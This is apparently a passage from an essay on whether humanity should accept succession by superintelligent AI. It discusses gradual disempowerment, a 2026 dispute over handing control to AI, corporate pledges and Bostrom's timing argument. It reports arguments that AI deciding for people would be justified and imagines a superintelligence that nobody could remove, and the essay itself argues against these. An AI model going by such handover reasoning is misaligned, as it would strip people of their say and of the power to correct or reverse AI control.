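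Agüera y Arcas's claim is hard to defend if it covers animals. The government of Tasmania paid hunters a bounty for thylacines, marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep, and the last known one died in a Hobart zoo in 1936. Humans have driven many other species to extinction unintentionally, by hunting them for food or clearing the forests they lived in. But strong parties sometimes leave weak ones alone. India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, whose small population has resisted contact, although the Indian navy could land there at any time. The islanders' safety depends on India keeping this policy.

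The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that people living with a superintelligence would not be free even if it were reliably kind. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from Marvin Minsky's remark in 1970 that, if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. He applies Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, on which one party dominates another if it *can* interfere in the other's choices without having to take account of the other's interests. On this theory, even a gentle master dominates a slave. Free citizens can look each other in the eye, but people living beside a superintelligence would have reason to flatter it, as dogs and cats please us so that we will feed them.

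Pettit thinks that government interference can also be compatible with freedom if citizens can contest what their government does. Sparrow adds that their ultimate check is the power to overthrow it. Most writers on superintelligence assume that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to overthrow it. Humans would then remain unfree even if the machine never wanted to hurt them, because only its own wishes would restrain it. Engineers might try to make it incapable of wanting to act against humans, but Sparrow doubts that they could, and he questions whether such a machine would be a genuine agent. He finds a "profound tension" between an AI's freedom and our own, and concludes that we have strong reason to halt research that might produce a superintelligence.

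Sparrow's standard may be too strict. Thomas Simpson argued in "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017) that any large enough group of citizens could unite to overpower the rest, so if the mere ability to interfere destroys freedom, nobody has ever been free. A republican could answer that freedom comes in degrees and depends on how difficult interference would be. By that measure, people in a decent democracy are fairly free, because a conspiracy against them would need millions of members who might refuse to join, whereas a single superintelligence could act without recruiting anyone. Several AIs with different makers and goals might restrain one another, but they might also agree to divide the world among themselves.

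Coexistence would also have to last a very long time. If the stronger party has a 1% chance of ending the arrangement each year, the chance that the arrangement lasts t years is 0.99^t, which is about 37% for a century and less than 1% for five centuries. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, the arrangement has about a 90% chance of lasting a century. The yearly risk might fall as habits of cooperation formed, but people would be relying on those habits after they had lost any power to enforce them.

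Whether a humanist could accept succession depends on what they value. Someone who cares only about welfare could accept humans living like well-kept pets if the risk of later mistreatment were low enough. Someone who believes in dignity could not, because adults would have lost the right to run their own lives. Either could accept AIs holding office on terms that humans could really enforce.

A person's reasons for accepting succession matter even when nobody is harmed. Suppose two visitors watch the 10,000 islanders die out, as all of them wished. The first approves because the islanders chose this freely and were well cared for. The second approves because he thinks less capable beings ought to make way for more capable ones. If one couple then decides to have a baby, the first visitor can be glad for them, but the second must regard the baby as an obstacle to more capable beings. A third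 visitor, who approves because the successors will be happier than humans, can remain a humanist only if he would leave the couple enough land to raise their child.

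## Putting human welfare at the centre of transition plans

The imagined islanders had spare farmland, decades to decide, and successors they knew to be conscious and kind. Governments and companies planning for powerful AI have none of these advantages, so the terms they insist on matter more.

A successionist's transition plan depends on why he favours succession. If he thinks the future belongs to the most capable, he will want to remove whatever slows the machines down, and the losses of weaker people will count for little. If he wants as much value as possible, as Shiller and Faggella do, he should first find out whether the successors would be conscious and happy. He could then shift resources to them, perhaps leaving humans the tiny share that Shulman and Bostrom suggest. Sutton would mainly keep governments from restricting AI and let people and machines work out their own terms.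 A humanist starts with the people who will live through the transition and asks what each of them could lose.

These plans might look alike for some years. Faggella and a humanist both have reason to slow the current race between companies, since a machine that killed everyone and felt nothing would be a disaster by either standard. They would disagree about a machine that was conscious, happy and harmless to life, but whose arrival left millions of people destitute. Faggella could consider the destitution justified, while a humanist would have to change the plan.

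### What a humanist plan must secure

A humanist plan has to secure survival, livelihood, a say in decisions, protection for the people least able to adapt, and the chance to reverse course.

Survival comes first because nobody may kill a person merely for the benefit of others. No plan can remove every risk, and people reasonably accept small ones, such as the risk of driving, when they share in the benefit. But some AI developers describe a much larger risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. This is his personal judgement, but if he is right, about eight billion people face a risk that very few of them have agreed to.

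If a person's claim to food and shelter doesn't depend on her usefulness, a transition plan must secure her livelihood even when her work is no longer needed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scenario in which companies adopt capable AI widely, and people lose their paid work and can no longer afford what they need to survive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted part of this scenario. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*, he stood by his statement that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. People would then need a right to an income that doesn't come from wages.

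It also matters who sets the terms of that income. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Amodei suggested in a 2024 essay that superintelligent systems might one day distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He offered this as one possibility and added that the distribution could derive from human values. Such a system might be generous, but if people had to earn their food by doing what a machine judged worth rewarding, their claim to it would again vary with their merits.

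People need a say because adults are entitled to run their own lives, and superior knowledge doesn't give anyone authority over them. They need a say in whether a system is built as well as in how it behaves. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that the industry asks only about behaviour. Anthropic and a nonprofit once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Anthropic's AI, Claude, but the companies decide what to do with such advice, and nobody voted on whether they should try to build machines that replace human workers. Amodei conceded part of the point in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, where he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions.

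If every person's welfare counts fully, a good average result isn't enough. Suppose a new system makes 90 people in a town $10,000 a year richer and costs the other ten their $30,000-a-year jobs. The town gains $600,000 a year in total, but ten households are ruined. A humanist would want the winners to compensate the losers and the change to be slow enough for people to adjust. With five years' notice, a 45-year-old interpreter may retrain, but a man with dementia who can't follow an automated telephone system will never learn to, so a plan that protects him has to keep people answering the phone.

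The chance to reverse course matters because planners make mistakes, and because people born later have a claim not to live under arrangements they can't change. A legal right to reverse a decision isn't enough if nobody has the means. A hospital that has employed no human surgeons for thirty years can't stop relying on its machines, even if its contract allows it to. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano, who formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, argues for preparing the means to stop early. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters most.

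### When institutions no longer need people

People could lose all five of these protections without anyone attacking them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen through ordinary decisions to use AI, with no hostile machine and no sudden leap in technology. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they can't function without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
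2. AI will be able to fill more and more of these roles, often at lower cost.
3. Organisations that replace people will tend to outcompete those that don't.
4. Institutions will therefore depend less on people and have less incentive to serve them.
5. People will by then have less money and power with which to correct the institutions.
6. So human welfare could collapse, perhaps permanently, even if nobody intends harm.

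In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives reasons to believe the third step. He says AI-run companies could work much faster than human ones because AIs decide faster and don't need the same motivation or pay, and that this might also be true of armies and governments. Even a small advantage adds up. If two companies start out equal and the one with human managers grows 2% a year more slowly, it will be about half the size of its rival after 35 years.

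The fourth step has some historical support. A government funded by oil revenue depends little on taxpayers, and many such governments have ignored their citizens' wishes. But Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, because it already had a strong parliament and independent courts. Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them, because pensioners vote and younger people love their parents and expect to grow old themselves.

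These exceptions suggest that good institutions can outlast the need for people's labour. They also suggest that those institutions depend on the people who staff them. Officials pay the pensions, and soldiers might refuse an order to cancel an election. If machines did both jobs, a pensioner's vote would count only as long as the machines, or whoever commanded them, chose to respect it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for combining a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted technological progress. That combination may not be stable, because people who are losing their livelihoods can strike, riot, or elect governments that close data centres. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that polls already show substantial public concern about both AI and the data centres it requires. A slow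 decline gives people time to react, but each step may look too small to be worth resisting.

Even if every step of this argument is right, human welfare might not collapse. Machines might care for people for their own sake, as parents care for babies who do nothing for them in return. But institutions now have self-interested as well as benevolent reasons to look after people, and without the self-interested ones, human welfare would depend entirely on goodwill. So even someone who cares only about welfare, and not at all about self-government, has a reason to want humans to keep some power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people should moderate the growth of AI's influence and find ways to strengthen their own, which they think will take regulation, international coordination and much more research.

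### The handover dispute of 2026

In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about this kind of drift. He adapted it into an essay, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which carries a note that the views are his own. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and decide where to invest. He argues that if human managers only slow the company down, its owners will have a strong incentive to let the AI systems run it, and that the same incentive will operate across the economy.

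Ball thinks many people who work on AI privately expect humans to lose their position as the world's leading actors, an expectation he calls the silent consensus. Some welcome it, while others dislike it but can't think of an arrangement that would survive the arrival of superintelligence. Ball says he despises the idea and rejects the sense that it is inevitable.

Ball gives two main reasons for keeping humans in charge. The first is that humans made civilisation and are stewards of what earlier generations left them. This attachment is reasonable, but it is a weak claim to rule because, as he admits, machines that have learned from nearly everything people wrote are also heirs of a sort. The second is that he doesn't lose his standing as a citizen when his neighbour has better judgement, so he shouldn't lose it when a machine is more intelligent either. The second reason is better for a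 humanist, because it protects people who have contributed nothing to civilisation as fully as those who have contributed a great deal.

The Axios report about Anthropic employees who favour a handover appeared a month later. Its sources are unnamed, but Mills also sets out the reasoning behind the view. On this view, if AI proves better than any human at curing disease and averting disasters, people who insist on keeping control are being unreasonable and may even be acting wrongly. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

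The comparison works only where people already agree on the goal. Nearly every passenger wants to arrive alive, so a lower death rate is a good reason to change drivers. A government also has to choose between goals, such as lower taxes and better care for the old. Voters can learn from statistics what they would give up with each choice, but a good safety record doesn't entitle a machine to choose for them.

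Amodei answered the report the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes quicker and better decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

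This is close to the humanist's argument against the ranking premise, since on this view a machine might govern better and still have no right to govern. Amodei treats particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, separately from government. He favours automating many of them because it would save lives, but he would consider limiting automation where AI builds its own successors too autonomously, and pausing it where people need more time to adjust to losing jobs. He also thinks people may want to keep doing some things themselves, even if AI does them better.

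The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports the post alongside his earlier remarks. In February he said that people would want to leave decisions to AI where lives or safety depended on them, and in 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders in research and give orders to humans. These remarks are compatible with his distinction if he meant particular tasks, and Mills quotes him as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

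The more serious difficulty is that automating enough tasks can amount to handing over government. Suppose a benefits office lets an AI draft its letters, later lets it assess claims, and then dismisses the staff who could check the assessments. The AI now decides how Parliament's laws apply to each applicant, although no minister ever proposed giving it that power. A humanist who accepts Amodei's distinction would therefore have to insist that somebody can still understand and overturn the AI's decisions, and that applicants can reach that person.

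Jan Leike of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI also reject a handover, though Barak does not assume that one will be avoided. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that AI systems have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Mowshowitz replies that staying in control on Barak's terms would require capping the pace of progress, and that Barak has no good way to do this.

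An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" explained in a comment why principles may not hold. He wrote that opposing a handover to machines is easy in principle, but organisations have succeeded by giving more and more of themselves to the machines, whatever their original goals. This is the third step of the gradual disempowerment argument.

Mowshowitz doesn't want a handover either, but he complains that its opponents have no better plan for a world with superintelligence. In *AI #197*, he writes that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan" and concludes that it would be close to insane to keep trying to build superintelligence without a good plan.

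*What Success Might Look Like* describes one alternative, in which a woman named Alice runs her own company with a superintelligence working for her, the economy is full of other superintelligences, and humans decide the direction of society. The essay doesn't cover how such a world could come about. A commenter quoted in *AI #161 Part 2* can imagine another, in which a single superintelligence enforces a few hard limits, especially on building rivals, and leaves people free within them, but doubts that this would count as human control. Such a ruler might secure people's survival and livelihoods and give them a say in most matters that affect them, but it would fail the requirement of reversibility because nobody could remove it.

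Even if Mowshowitz is right that nobody has a good alternative to a handover, that doesn't make a handover acceptable. If every available way of building superintelligence would wrong people, a humanist should conclude that nobody may build it yet. Somebody might still find a good plan, but the people who want to build superintelligence, rather than the public, should have to find one first.

### Promises about AI and people

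Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced in November 2025 that the division would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people and has limits on its autonomy, with medicine and clean energy among its main uses. This definition rules out control succession as a goal, but it leaves open which people the AI will serve when their interests conflict, as when a company buys a system to replace its staff. In 2026, Amodei complained that some rival chief executives repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products, and Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*).

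Suleyman has also argued against building AI that seems to be a person, which would avoid some conflicts between human and machine welfare. According to *AI #197*, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety has proposed "neutralization", which means changing AI systems to remove any grounds for saying they deserve rights. Mowshowitz answers that people who don't want AIs that might deserve rights should consider not building them. If a system might already be conscious, a humanist has reason to agree with him, because altering an existing being so that nobody has to consider its interests is very different from never creating it.

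The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, is much stricter than anything the companies have promised. One signatory's post, *the perpetual technological cage*, gives the text of the statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". These conditions address survival and give people a say in whether to build the technology at all. They also preserve the chance to change course by postponing an irreversible step.

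The statement's introduction mentions economic obsolescence and loss of dignity, but its conditions don't require a guaranteed income or protection for minorities. A machine could be safe, controllable and popular with 70% of the public, and still ruin many of the other 30%. The statement also doesn't specify how much public support is enough, or whether it must include support from people in poor countries. Its brevity probably helped it attract signatures from people who agree on little else, but a government trying to carry it out would have to settle these questions.

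Sam Altman's statements have varied more. In his 2017 essay on merging, he guessed that humans would either serve as the biological bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. In May 2026 he spoke of building tools that elevate people. The two ideas are hard to combine, because people can stop using a tool but may be unable to separate from a machine they have merged with. He may have changed his mind since 2017, or he may think tools will eventually lead to a merger.

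By November 2026 he was saying, as Mills quotes him, "I want people to have the agency over the future". The Straits Times also reports him saying that if the trade for curing cancer is that people lose all control and voice in the future, it is "a terrible sales pitch". He is surely right, but how well a trade sells does not determine whether it is right. Even if people became willing to make the trade, a humanist would still object to imposing it on those who refused.

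Politicians and clergy have joined the argument. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not to robots, and Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* appeared earlier in the same year. None of these declarations binds a company that finds it costly to keep. A better test of a declaration is whether its author agrees to let somebody else enforce it.

### Whether protection becomes central control

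Sutton worries about enforcement. He thinks that people who control AI in the name of safety will end up controlling other people, and some business critics suspect that this is already the purpose. Hindustan Times quotes Aidan Gomez, the founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, asking whether a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should set safety standards for the whole world. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, thinks the leading firms are asking for government intervention to protect themselves from competitors. He notes that any company that wants to slow down can do so without permission. Amodei answers that companies that agreed to slow down together could be accused of collusion unless the government exempted them from competition law.

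Ball's own remedies show how easily a defence of human freedom can end up restricting it. According to a critical article in The Harvard Salient, *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, he suggested restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. He preferred agreements and incentives to direct bans, which he feared would drive development underground as the war on drugs did. The Salient replies that this could give a few companies, presumably including his employer, a taxpayer-funded monopoly.

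The argument about gradual disempowerment makes Sutton's worry more serious. A government with sole control of advanced AI would no longer need its citizens' labour or taxes, and might not need them as soldiers. If institutions serve people partly because they need those people, such a government would have less reason to serve its citizens than any dictatorship has had. Human control would then mean control by a very small number of people, and most people would have no more say than if a machine ruled them.

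But the same argument counts against Sutton's alternative. He wants decentralised cooperation without limits on AI, and the decentralised decisions of competing firms and governments are what push people out of their roles. Each firm can want all firms to keep their human staff and still dismiss its own because it expects the others to dismiss theirs.

A humanist needs limits that don't give the enforcer the power he takes from others. Nuclear inspectors are a partial model, because they check whether governments are diverting material to weapons without acquiring any weapons themselves. A body that verified a ban on superintelligence could likewise have no right to build it. Amodei has made a roughly similar point. He told CBS that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, and that he would favour some kind of oversight by a group of elected governments.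 He admits this would take years to set up. Inspectors who monitored large computing centres would also intrude on the firms that own them, but they would have no reason to control what ordinary people say or read, which is the part of Sutton's comparison that should worry a humanist most.

### The cost of delay to people who are dying

Slowing AI down could also harm some of the people a humanist most wants to protect. If someone with motor neurone disease has three years to live and advanced AI would otherwise find a cure in two, a five-year pause would take away her chance of living decades longer.

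Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. Unlike his calculation about astronomical waste, it considers only people who already exist. For them, he says, building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, namely ageing and disease. *Import AI 445* (2026) quotes his reply to writers who warn that everyone will die if anyone builds it: "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies."

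His models account for progress in safety, better quality of life after superintelligence, and the diminishing value of extra years of life. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving more weight to benefits for people who are worse off moves the best date for superintelligence even earlier, so concern for them becomes a reason for speed. *Import AI 445* reports that he thinks a pause near the very end of development might make sense but would be risky.

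A simple calculation shows why people would disagree about waiting. Let p be the risk that superintelligence kills everyone if developers launch it today, q the risk if they wait a year, and m a person's chance of dying of something else during that year. Her chance of living to enjoy the benefits is 1 − p without the delay and (1 − m)(1 − q) with it. If p is 20%, the delay improves her chance only if it lowers the risk by more than the amount in the last column:

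| Person | Chance of dying within the year | Necessary reduction in the 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy young adult | 0.1% | 0.08 percentage points |
| Person of about 60 | 1% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Person in their mid-eighties | 10% | 8.9 percentage points |
| Patient with a terminal illness | 50% | No reduction is enough |

The figures are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out both the ordinary year of life that everyone gains by waiting and what people want for their children. Including these would strengthen the case for delay, especially for the young. But the terminally ill patient in the last row might still do best if developers launched at once, even with a one-in-five risk that everybody dies.

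She may reasonably accept that risk for herself. But a surgeon operates on one patient, who consents, whereas superintelligence would put everybody at risk at once, including healthy children. Doctors often let dying patients try dangerous drugs, but they wouldn't offer one that had a 20% chance of starting a fatal epidemic. The dying have a strong claim to help, but not to help that puts everyone else's life at such risk. And if people die of old age, one generation after another, they can leave children and grandchildren behind, which matters a great deal to them if Scheffler is right.

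In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to dwell too much on the specific numbers, and says that working out the best date all things considered would mean weighing important factors he has left out. He also accepts that the best date could be later, perhaps by fifty years, if medicine found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence. How much harm delay would do therefore depends on what safer methods can achieve. *Keep The Future Human* proposes that developers build powerful AI tools that remain strictly under human control, and combine them in ways people can understand. If such tools could cure most diseases, a ban on superintelligence would harm the sick much less, but nobody yet knows whether they could.

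The case for speed also assumes that the cures would reach the people who need them. If the worst off are given extra weight, that should include the poor, who are likely to wait longest for expensive treatments and to lose their livelihoods soonest. A company that cites the sick as its reason for hurrying should therefore be willing to say who will get the medicine and at what price. Because delay harms the sick and mostly benefits others, those who ask for it should in turn support more spending on medical research and let safe, specialised medical AI go ahead while they hold back other AI.
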